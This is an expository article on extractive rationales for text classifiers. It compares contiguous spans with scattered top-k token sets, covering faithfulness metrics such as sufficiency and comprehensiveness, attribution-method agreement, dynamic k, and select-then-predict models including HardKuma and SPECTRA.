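# Contiguous spans and scattered token sets as explanations of text models

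## What a rationale is and how the two types differ

In natural language processing, a rationale is the part of an input text that someone presents as the reason for a model's output. The model is usually a text classifier, which splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or violation or no violation for a human rights case. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and the probabilities alone don't show which words produced them. A rationale is meant to show this by selecting the tokens that led to the output.

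Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the rationale in its present form in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained a network to select the words that justified its ratings of beer reviews. If the network gave a beer five stars for its look, they wanted it to also return the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selection had to be short and coherent, and it had to be enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, lists "extractive rationale", "evidence" (common in fact-checking) and "highlight" as other names for the same thing. Some researchers prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests human-like intent.

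Rationales in this sense differ from free-text explanations, which a person or a model writes from scratch. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, a dog runs on a track in one sentence and around its yard in another. A free-text explanation of why the sentences conflict is that race tracks are not usually found in yards. A rationale cannot include that fact because it consists only of words selected from the two sentences, which do not contain it.

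### Two constraints on a mask

A rationale for a text of n tokens is a binary mask of length n, in which a one marks a token that belongs to the rationale. The number of ones is the rationale length, k. The rationale type is a rule about where the ones can appear.

A contiguous rationale is a single unbroken span of k tokens, while the k tokens in a token-set rationale can be anywhere in the text. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, gave the selection rules that later work adopted. Both rules start from a score for each token. The contiguous rule picks the span of length k with the highest total score, and the top-k rule picks the k tokens with the highest scores, wherever they are. Top-k is by far the most common way to choose a token set, but there are others.

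Consider a one-line film review that a classifier has labelled positive: "a superb cast in a film that earns its truly wonderful ending". It has 12 tokens, and k = 3. Given scores that put "superb", "truly" and "wonderful" at the top, the two rationales are:

- token set: {superb, truly, wonderful}, with the mask 010000000110
- span: "truly wonderful ending", with the mask 000000000111

The span includes "ending", which has no obvious sentiment, because the span must have a third adjacent word. It leaves out "superb", which is eight places away from "truly".

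Spans are a small subset of token sets. The 12-token review has 220 possible sets of 3 tokens, of which only 10 are contiguous. The gap widens quickly with length. A 300-token passage has 241 possible spans of 60 tokens and roughly 10^64 possible token sets of that size. Because every span is also a token set, an exhaustive search would always find a token set at least as good as the best span, by whatever measure is used. The top-k rule doesn't guarantee this, because it adds up individual token scores without accounting for how the chosen tokens work together.

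Much practical work sits between the two constraints. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, extracted several spans from each decision of the European Court of Human Rights. Their documents averaged about 4,300 tokens, and they reasoned that a legal decision rarely rests on one passage. They also required at least five tokens per span, because a single token is very unlikely to be a meaningful reason in law. Lei and colleagues took a softer route and penalised each switch between selected and unselected words during training, which favours phrases without forcing them into one piece. (The span in the film review has one such switch, the token set four.)

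A rationale made of whole sentences is another intermediate form. The mask can select any sentences, adjacent or not, but cannot select only part of one. In the datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović list, the unit ranges from single words to paragraphs, and most of the datasets' creators set no restriction. A sentence-level rationale would be useless for the film review, which is a single sentence, but it may be the natural choice for a contract or a medical article.

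### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two things people mean by "a good rationale". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a reader may well accept "truly wonderful ending" as the reason for a positive label, but if the classifier responded only to "superb", the rationale is plausible and unfaithful.

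Jacovi and Goldberg regard this combination as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking whether users perform better with explanations does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies what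 it explains and will fail on some inputs.

The best-known attempt to measure both properties together is ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled from seven existing datasets. The tasks range from classifying the sentiment of film reviews to inferring a clinical trial's result from its published report. In each dataset, human annotators have marked the text that supports the correct label. To measure plausibility, DeYoung and colleagues compare a model's rationale with the human one, both token by token and span by span. A predicted span matches a human span if their overlap is more than half of their combined extent.

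The choice between token-level and span-level measures affects how each type of rationale scores. On film reviews, a version of Lei and colleagues' model trained without human rationales scored 0.322 on the token-level measure and 0.012 on the span-level one. The model could select any subset of the text, and scattered words can match many of the marked tokens while almost never covering half of a marked phrase.

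### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER measures faithfulness with erasure tests, which delete part of the text, run the model again, and record how the output changes. It computes two quantities from p(text), the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction when it receives that text.

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text without the rationale)

drop in ERASER's sufficiency test = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

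High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed, so the prediction depended on something in it. A small drop in the sufficiency test means the rationale was nearly enough by itself. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the whole film review, 0.90 on the token set "superb truly wonderful" and 0.55 on the remaining text, "a cast in a film that earns its ending". The comprehensiveness of the token set is then 0.40, and the drop in the sufficiency test is 0.05.

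The direction of the sufficiency score is a trap for anyone who compares papers. DeYoung and colleagues call the drop itself "sufficiency", so in ERASER's tables a lower value is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned it round:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))

Under this definition higher is better, and the token set above scores 0.95. A model is sometimes more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, and the max(0, …) in Carton and colleagues' formula gives every such text a perfect score of 1. In ERASER, for example, one scoring method produced an average drop in confidence of −0.154 on a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

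Namazov and colleagues follow the reversed version, but other papers still use the original. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega's *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) both report a drop, with values near zero best. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) follows a third convention, which does not use probabilities. It counts how often the predicted label stays the same when the model receives only the rationale, so higher is better, as in the reversed version.

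Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues show for some models and inputs. Redundant evidence can cause the two measures to disagree. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator had marked. That rationale had a sufficiency of 1.0 (higher is better) but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the unmarked attack was enough to preserve the prediction. The scores were reversed for a pair of sentences about a man who "sits" on a couch and is "laying" down on it. Deleting those two words destroyed the prediction (comprehensiveness 0.999), but the words alone did not support it (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned that the two words conflict.

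They also found that an empty rationale can score very well. For a harmless comment in which nobody had marked anything, sufficiency was 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even for a blank input. Normalised versions of both measures correct for this by using the blank input as a baseline.

Erasure tests have weaknesses that changing the formula does not fix. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the tests assume some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. "Superb" and "wonderful" may not be independent, since either could be enough for a positive label. Deletion also leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a review that reads "superb truly wonderful". Researchers still use the tests: the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls the two measures widely adopted, and *SAE-Audit* (2026) applies them to passages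 that large language models quote from clinical-trial protocols.

### Where the scores come from

Both selection rules need a score for each token, and a method that supplies such scores is called a feature attribution method. The score is meant to express how much the token contributed to this particular output. Several methods are in common use:

- Attention: the weights with which the network mixes information from different tokens, read as importance.
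- Gradient methods: how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token, sometimes multiplied by those numbers.
- Integrated gradients: the gradients summed along a straight path from a blank input to the real one.
- LIME: a simple model fitted to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of the text.

ERASER gives some idea of how much these methods disagree. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-scored tokens at five cut-offs, from 1% to 50% of the text, and averaged the model's loss of confidence, a measure called comprehensiveness. On film reviews, with a classifier built on the pretrained language model BERT, the average loss was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. But attention agreed better with the human annotators, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME had higher comprehensiveness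 than attention on all seven datasets, while attention was closer to the human annotations on five of them.

This is decent evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge, but it hardly shows that improving one means sacrificing the other, since LIME led on both in the remaining two datasets. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention did poorly because each token's representation already contains information from its neighbours by the time the network applies the attention weights. A high weight on "ending" may therefore reflect information from "wonderful".

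Some systems train a component to choose the mask directly instead of using attribution scores, as Lei and colleagues did. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) notes that such systems are also meant to produce rationales that people can read, whereas work on attribution often focuses on mathematical measures of faithfulness.

An attribution for the film review is a list of 12 numbers. To turn it into a rationale, someone has to decide how many tokens to keep and whether they must be adjacent. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) treat scoring method, length and type as three separate choices. Practitioners had mostly made these choices ad hoc and then applied them to a whole dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras worked with six scoring methods and the two types, so a single prediction had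 up to twelve candidate rationales even with the length fixed.

A rationale's length is usually expressed as a percentage of the text, so 3 of the 12 tokens in the film review come to 25%. Jain and colleagues matched the average length of human rationales, rounded to the nearest ten percent, and used 20% where no human rationales existed.

Because the choices are separate, a comparison of types is informative only if the scoring method and the length stay the same. Length is the easier of the two to get wrong. A longer rationale removes more of the text when it is deleted and leaves more of it when it stands alone, so it tends to do better on both tests whatever its type. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that its span-based explanations typically contained more tokens than its token-based ones, so it selected additional token-based explanations until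 both kinds altered the same number of tokens.

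## Turning token scores into a span or a token set

An attribution method produces one score per token, and a selection rule turns those scores into a mask. These are invented scores for the film review from the previous section:

| a | superb | cast | in | a | film | that | earns | its | truly | wonderful | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

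The top-k rule needs only the ranking:

1. Sort the tokens by score, highest first.
2. Keep the first k, and put a one in the mask at each of their positions.

The contiguous rule slides a window of k tokens along the text:

1. Add up the scores of tokens 1 to k. Record this sum and its starting position as the best so far.
2. Move the window one token to the right. Add the score of the token that enters and subtract the score of the token that leaves.
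3. If the new sum is higher than the best so far, record it and its starting position instead.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the window reaches the end of the text.

With k = 3, the top-k rule keeps "superb", "wonderful" and "truly", whose scores sum to 0.90. The three-word window starts on "a superb cast", with a sum of 0.47. Two steps later, it no longer includes "superb" and the sum has fallen to 0.08. The last window, "truly wonderful ending", has the highest sum of any window, 0.59, but it leaves out "superb", the highest-scored word in the review.

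The running sum in step 2 keeps the search fast. Summing every 60-token window in a 300-token passage from scratch would take about 14,000 additions. The running sum needs about 540 additions and subtractions, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sorting is slightly slower, but both rules take little compute compared with the scoring. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) note in *UNIREX* that methods that score a token by removing it typically run the model once per token.

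As k grows, the top-k rule only adds tokens to its set, while the best window can jump to another part of the text. In the review, the best window is "superb" at k = 1 and "truly wonderful" at k = 2. It does not include "superb" again until k = 10, the shortest length that fits both "superb" and "wonderful".

### What a higher sum means

The top-k sum is never below the sum of the best window. To prove it, list the scores of the whole text in descending order, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ. Then take any window of k tokens and list its scores in the same way, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₖ. Every token in the window is also in the text, so the text has at least i tokens that score wᵢ or more. That means sᵢ ≥ wᵢ for every i from 1 to k, and adding up these k inequalities gives

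s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ ≥ w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ

The left side is the top-k sum. The two sides are equal only if the window's scores are the k highest in the text.

This inequality would hold even if the scores were random numbers. It would be evidence about the model only if the model's output were a sum of separate contributions, one from each token, and the scores measured those contributions correctly. Text classifiers do not generally work like that. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several attribution methods put "positive" among their top 10% of tokens without the words before it. Such a rationale can have a high sum and still suggest the opposite label. One method, Grad-ELLM, did select the whole phrase under the same top-10% rule, so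 a token set can contain a phrase if the scores are right.

Single-token scores cannot fully describe tokens that interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two tokens are both present and 0 otherwise. Give the tokens scores a and b, and compare the sum of the scores with the model's output for each possible input. The first token alone produces an error of |a|, the second alone |b|, and the pair |1 − a − b|. These errors add up to at least 1 whatever a and b are. A single score of 1 for the pair as a unit produces no error.

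*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. They call the mismatch "insertion error" and derive a lower bound on it for functions in which overlapping groups of features multiply together. The bounds they computed grew exponentially with the number of features. If scores can be assigned to groups of features, a function with m such terms needs at most m groups to bring the error to zero. The theorems are about models that predict by adding up contributions, which a standard BERT classifier doesn't do, but anyone who ranks rationales by the sum of their scores makes the same additive assumption. The result doesn't favour spans, because the tokens in a group can be anywhere in the text.

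### Choosing the length

Neither selection rule sets k. If all scores are positive, every extra token raises the sum, so a rule that maximised the sum would return the whole text. Besides the usual fixed percentage, Chan and colleagues mention a score threshold, which keeps every token that scores above a set value. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, see problems with both a fixed threshold and a fixed k. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for sentence length, although scores tend to be lower in longer sentences. A fixed k can leave out a token that scores almost as high as the last one included, or include tokens with very low scores just to reach k.

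Chrysostomou and Aletras choose the rationale length separately for each text. They mask the top-scored token, then the top two, and so on up to a cap, and measure how much the model's output changes each time. They then use the length that changes the output most. The same search works with windows, and can also be used to choose between a window and a scattered token set for each text. With a cap of 20% of the text, the average length was 15% or 16%. With the 10% cap they used for abstracts of clinical trials, it was 7%.

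These shorter rationales were usually somewhat less sufficient than rationales at the full cap, but most were at least as comprehensive. The largest gain was for spans on the clinical-trial abstracts, which became 1.5 times as comprehensive with one scoring method. The gain is partly a result of the search method, which maximises a quantity very close to comprehensiveness. Still, a fixed percentage can limit a short text's rationale to one word. For the review "It's just incredibly dull", a 20% rationale contained only "incredibly". After Chrysostomou and Aletras raised the cap to 40% and let the scoring method vary as well, the rationale was "incredibly dull".

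Another option is to share one token budget across a whole dataset, so that some texts get long rationales and others short ones. For token sets, Jain and colleagues gave every text a small guaranteed share, then allotted the rest to the highest-scored tokens anywhere in the dataset. For spans, they started with the shortest allowed window in each text, then repeatedly chose a window one token longer in whichever text this would raise the sum of scores most.

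When Jain and colleagues trained classifiers on the selected text alone, the shared budget gave a lower F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) than the per-text budget in all ten comparisons with spans. Five of these differences were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.043. With token sets, none of the nine differences they report was significant. They still describe the two budgets as performing about the same.

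The step-by-step search may be part of the reason. With top-k, each extra token adds less than the one before, so taking the largest next gain also gives the largest total. This isn't true of windows. In the film review, going from eight tokens to nine raises the best window's sum by only 0.01, but going from nine to ten raises it by 0.37, because the window can then reach from "superb" to "wonderful". A search that looks only one token ahead would use up its budget on other texts before reaching ten tokens in this one.

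### Several spans and whole phrases

A selection rule can also limit the number of pieces. A limit of one piece gives a contiguous rationale, and a limit of k pieces lets the k selected tokens be anywhere in the text. In the film review, two pieces are enough to recover the whole top-3 set, since the scores of "superb" and "truly wonderful" sum to 0.90. The single span scores 0.31 less only because it can't include a second piece.

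The pieces can also be grammatical phrases. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) divides a sentence into non-overlapping phrases and scores each one, using recurrent networks, an older kind of neural network. Because phrases have natural boundaries, this avoids cutting an expression off partway through, as a window limited to k tokens can.

If the scores are for single tokens, they must be combined to score a phrase, and the method can change which phrase scores higher. Sums favour long phrases, while averages favour short ones. For example, "its truly wonderful ending" has a higher sum than "a superb cast" (0.61 against 0.47) but a lower average (0.153 against 0.157), because it is one token longer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores.

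Scoring the phrase directly avoids this choice. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) hide a sentence, phrase or word as a unit and measure how much the model's output changes. If the unit is "very little positive", its score reflects the three words together. To find the phrases, they use a parser that works out which words depend on which, split the sentence into parts below a maximum length, and then merge some of the shortest parts. They score whole sentences first and break only a few of them into phrases or words, which limits the number of model runs on a long document.

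In tests on summarisation and question answering, this system ranked the relevant parts of the input first more often than two existing methods did. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the phrases. One of the two methods, a version of LIME, used exactly the same units, so the advantage over it must come from the scoring.

### Dynamic k

Kamp and colleagues' own proposal in 2023 was to read the length off the scores. Their method, dynamic k, treats the scores as a sequence and keeps a token if it meets two conditions:

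- its score is higher than those of both its immediate neighbours
- its score is higher than the average for the text

The average score in the film review is 0.102. "Superb" and "wonderful" are both local peaks above that, so k = 2. "Truly" scores 0.12, which is above average, but it is not a peak because its neighbour "wonderful" scores higher. "Earns" is a local peak, but its score of 0.08 is below average. Two adjacent tokens can never both be peaks, so dynamic k always produces a scattered set. The rationale is that a run of high scores is one signal, and its highest token can stand for the whole run.

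Kamp and colleagues tested the method on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had marked the words that explained each label, about four per pair. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The average dynamic k ranged from 4.5 to 7.3 depending on the attribution method, fairly close to the human figure given that the algorithm had no access to the annotations. Dynamic k improved agreement with other attribution methods mainly for two gradient-based methods. For one of them, gradients multiplied by the input, agreement was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4. For both methods, dynamic k gave no improvement over fixed values above 5.

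Dynamic k is most useful when there are no human annotations for choosing a sensible number of tokens. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated key tokens may not match the way people group words into phrases, and this concern led to their next study.

### Whether methods agree on phrases when they disagree on words

Different attribution methods often select different tokens for the same prediction. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the 20 highest-scored tokens from five methods. On an abstract about general pathological conditions, no token appeared in all five lists. The average overlap between two lists (the number of tokens in both, divided by the number in either) was 0.171. The test used a single abstract per category, so the exact figure means little.

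Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, examined whether methods that select different words still select them from the same phrases. They again used DistilBERT and e-SNLI, training the model from ten different random starting points. They used the version whose scores varied least from the others, which reached an F1 score of 0.89. They compared six attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, each of these multiplied by the input, LIME, and Partition SHAP, which like LIME hides parts of the text and records the effect.

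A parser cut each sentence pair into short, non-overlapping phrases such as "the ships" or "are unloading", with each punctuation mark as a separate unit. The average pair had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases, so most phrases were one or two tokens long. A method counted as selecting a phrase if it selected at least one token in it. The top four tokens (k = 4) fell in about 3.5 different phrases.

In one 13-token example about shipyard workers, no two methods had the same top four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens were in at least one method's top four. But most methods' top four included at least one token from "are standing" and at least one from "are unloading".

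Two patterns in the data suggested that some methods find the right part of the text but select the wrong word. The first is punctuation, which made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and for both methods that multiply by the input. Nearly every sentence in the dataset ends with a full stop, so one is very unlikely to help the model tell one label from another. Kamp and colleagues suggest that a high score on punctuation might mark the approximate location of a signal.

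The second pattern appears in determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships". Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of the phrases that Kamp and colleagues examined. In 899 of those, or 46%, gradients multiplied by the input selected the determiner, and the two methods seldom selected both words. This shows a consistent difference within phrases, but not how often the methods select the same phrase, because Kamp and colleagues included only phrases that both methods, as well as LIME and Partition SHAP, had selected.

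#### Agreement and chance

A better test is to measure agreement on tokens and then on phrases. Kamp and colleagues take every token that at least one method selected, work out the share of methods that selected it, and average those shares. For a pair of methods this gives

agreement = ½ + ½ × (tokens selected by both ÷ tokens selected by either)

A score of 0.5 means the two methods have no tokens in common, and 1 means they selected the same tokens. The token set and the span in the film review share "truly" and "wonderful" out of four tokens, so their agreement is 0.75. The calculation for phrases is the same.

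With dynamic k, the average agreement across all pairs of methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. These scores correspond to two methods sharing 22% of the tokens that either selected, and 38% of the phrases.

Some of that rise would happen with random selections. There are fewer phrases than tokens, so a method that selects four tokens covers 16% of the tokens but 23% of the phrases, and two random selections overlap more when measured in phrases. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, and concluded that agreement exceeded chance by more for phrases (0.12) than for tokens (0.07). However, the chance estimates use a fixed k of 4, while the agreement figures come from dynamic k, which selected between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens on average.

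They also calculated a chance level that does match. They shuffled each method's scores within each text, applied dynamic k to the shuffled scores, and measured agreement between the original and shuffled selections. The table gives this chance level for each method, along with the method's lowest and highest agreement with the other five.

| Method | Chance, tokens | Chance, phrases | Agreement, tokens | Agreement, phrases |
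|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.64–0.82 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Plain gradients | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Gradients × input | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.66–0.70 |

The average chance level in the table rises from 0.58 for tokens to 0.66 for phrases. Agreement rises by the same amount, 0.08, so in this comparison moving to phrases increases agreement no more than chance would.

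These results also count against the suggestion that some methods find the right place but the wrong word. If integrated gradients did this, their agreement with the other methods should be well above chance on phrases, but it was below chance on both tokens and phrases. For gradients multiplied by the input, agreement barely exceeded chance even with the method they agreed with most.

Kamp and colleagues then changed the second condition of dynamic k, so that a token's score had to be above the average of the positive scores only. This reduced k to between 3.3 and 4.6 and brought every method to chance level or above. For integrated gradients, agreement was then 0.55 to 0.58 on tokens, where chance was 0.55, and 0.61 to 0.64 on phrases, where chance was 0.59. Agreement exceeded chance by about 0.02 more on phrases than on tokens, which is a small sign of shared location but much weaker evidence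 than one might expect from the determiner pattern.

The same caution applies to the benefit of dynamic k over a fixed k of 4. On tokens, the original version of dynamic k raised agreement by at most 0.02 for pairs that included integrated gradients or gradients multiplied by the input. On phrases, it raised agreement by up to 0.07, with the largest gain between those two methods. But those two methods also selected more phrases, rising from 3.7 and 3.6 to 6.9 and 6.5. Two random selections of those sizes from 15.3 phrases would agree at roughly 0.57 before the change and 0.64 after it, an increase as large as the whole gain. Kamp and colleagues recognise that selecting more phrases makes agreement easier, and they tested other thresholds for that reason.

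#### Agreement is not faithfulness

Even agreement well above chance would not show that a rationale is faithful, but Kamp and colleagues argue that agreement can serve as a proxy for faithfulness. They reason that a finding is more likely to be correct when different techniques confirm it, so a method that disagrees with most of the others is more likely to be unfaithful. They therefore suspect that integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input are unfaithful.

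The argument depends on the methods being independent, and the paper warns that some may correlate by design. LIME and Partition SHAP agreed more than any other pair, but both work by hiding parts of the text, so they may also make the same mistakes. Disagreement does not necessarily mean that a method is wrong. If "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive label, two methods can each choose a different one, and both words will support the prediction.

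Disagreement within phrases affects the choice between spans and token sets. Suppose a second attribution method gives the film review the same scores, except that "wonderful" gets 0.09 and "ending" gets 0.38. The top-3 set changes to "superb", "truly" and "ending". The best window is still "truly wonderful ending", because moving score between tokens inside the window leaves its sum at 0.59. A span is therefore less sensitive to the scoring method when the methods differ only within a phrase. It is also less informative, since it cannot show whether the model responded to "wonderful" or to "ending". Kamp and colleagues think it fair to overlook such differences in e-SNLI, where sentence pairs with different labels usually differ by more than one word, but they note that the difference between a noun and its modifier can matter a great deal in other tasks.

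## Models that predict from the rationale alone

An attribution method explains a classifier that has read the whole text, so the rationale may leave out words that the classifier used. A select-then-predict model avoids this by using two networks. The selector reads the whole text and produces a mask, and the predictor receives only the selected tokens and returns the label. The predictor can't reuse the selector's internal representations of those tokens, because they already contain information from neighbouring words.

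For the film review, the predictor would receive either "superb truly wonderful" or "truly wonderful ending". The rationale type therefore affects the prediction itself, so the types can be compared by training a model with each and seeing which predicts better. This comparison also avoids a weakness of erasure tests, which give fragments to a classifier trained on whole texts.

### The contiguity penalty

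Lei and colleagues trained the two networks together on beer reviews and their star ratings, without any human rationales. Training lowers this cost:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The prediction error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last term, zₜ is the mask's value for word t, so the sum counts the switches between selected and unselected words. The researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

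Here are two masks for an eight-word text, each with three selected words:

- 00111000 has two switches, so its sum is 2.
- 10100100 has five switches, so its sum is 5.

A piece in the middle of the text adds 2 to the sum, and a piece at either end adds 1. (These counts compare only neighbouring words within the text. An implementation that placed an unselected position before the first word would give the scattered mask a sum of 6.)

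For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the two penalties total 7λ₁ for the span and 13λ₁ for the scattered mask. They tried three values of λ₁, and with the middle one, 0.0003, the difference is 0.0018. The scattered mask has the lower total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than that. Their best network had an average squared error of 0.0087 when it read full reviews, so the scattered words would have to improve the prediction noticeably.

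The weights also determine when filling a gap between two selected pieces lowers the total penalty. Selecting all the words in the gap adds λ₁ per word but removes two switches, which subtracts 4λ₁. If the prediction stays the same, filling a gap of up to three words therefore lowers the total. The mask 11111100 has penalties of only 8λ₁, although it selects twice as many words as 10100100. The penalty thus encourages a small number of spans, but it does not require a single one. In the film review, seven words separate "superb" from "truly wonderful". Joining them would add 7λ₁ and subtract 4λ₁, so a model that needed all three words would keep two pieces.

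The average beer review had about 145 words, which allows more than 10^43 masks, far too many to evaluate. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few masks for each review, scored each one, and adjusted the selector to make poorly scoring masks less likely. This technique, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning.

"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tests its rationales by measuring the share of selected words that came from sentences annotators had matched to the right aspect of the beer. The share was 96% for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. An attention-based model that selected about as many words scored 81%, 88% and 65%. These are good results for a model trained without human rationales, but they don't show that it selected phrases, because any word from the right sentence counts and scattered words could score just as well.

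They also compared two kinds of selector. One chose each word independently, given the text, and the other took its earlier choices into account. The second kind is better suited to selecting phrases, but it was only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points more precise.

The contiguity penalty is zero both for an empty mask and for one that selects the whole text, because neither has any switches. The other two terms therefore have to prevent these extremes. When Jain and colleagues rebuilt the model with BERT, it often selected everything or nothing. They changed the length penalty so that it applied only above a target length, tried 20 combinations of weights, and still had to cut the rationales to the target length at test time. Results also varied with the random seed. On SST, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, F1 for spans ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 over five runs.

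### HardKuma

REINFORCE relies on sampling because a yes-or-no choice has no gradient for training to follow. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced that choice with a random variable called HardKuma, which can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. It works in three steps:

1. Draw a value between 0 and 1 from a Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape the selector sets separately for each word.
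2. Stretch the range a little, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Change any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

The third step gives exact zeros, so the mask can hide a word completely. Between the two limits, a small change in the selector's output makes a small change in the mask, which provides a usable gradient. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes the same stretching and clipping with a different starting distribution.

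HardKuma also controls length more directly. Bastings and colleagues set a target share of the text to select, and Lagrangian relaxation adjusts the weight on the length penalty during training, increasing it when the model selects too much and reducing it when the model selects too little. A penalty on switches still encourages contiguity. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) call this penalty by its statistical name, the fused lasso. As in Lei and colleagues' model, the selection can still contain several separate pieces.

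### SPECTRA

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removed the sampling altogether. Their selector gives each token a score, and the model then searches for the mask with the highest total. With a single bonus r for every pair of neighbours, the total is

total = (sum of the selected tokens' scores) + r × (number of adjacent pairs in which both tokens are selected)

The mask can include at most a fixed percentage of the text, while the other two models use length penalties rather than a hard limit.

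The bonus has almost the same effect as the penalty on switches. A mask with k tokens in m pieces has k − m adjacent pairs, so each additional piece loses one bonus of r. The two differ only at the ends of the text, where Lei and colleagues' penalty is half as large but the bonus is unchanged.

Applied to the scores from the previous section, with a budget of three tokens, the two candidate masks for the film review have these totals:

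- "superb", "truly" and "wonderful": 0.90 + r
- "truly wonderful ending": 0.59 + 2r

SPECTRA selects the scattered set if r is below 0.31 and the span if r is above 0.31. When all scores are positive, r = 0 gives the top-k rule and a large enough r gives the contiguous rule, so SPECTRA can be set anywhere between the two types.

The search scans the text from left to right and tracks how much of the budget it has used, so its running time grows with the text's length times the budget. During training, SPECTRA uses a relaxed version of the problem in which a token can have a weight between 0 and 1. This version has exact gradients and still gives many tokens a weight of zero.

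#### How these models performed

Guerreiro and Martins compared SPECTRA with HardKuma and with three versions of Lei and colleagues' model, which differed in how they estimated gradients. SPECTRA reached an F1 score of 0.80 on SST, 0.92 on news topics, 0.90 on long film reviews and 0.91 on hotel reviews. HardKuma scored almost as high overall, with 0.80, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.90, but only after careful tuning. Some HardKuma runs on beer reviews selected nothing, and agreement with human highlights ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 depending on the random seed.

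They also tested fusedmax, an attention mechanism that encourages contiguity but does not control length. On SST, it selected 14% of the text in one run and all of it in another, with an average of 60%. Without a limit on length, encouraging the selection of adjacent words can easily lead to selecting the whole text.

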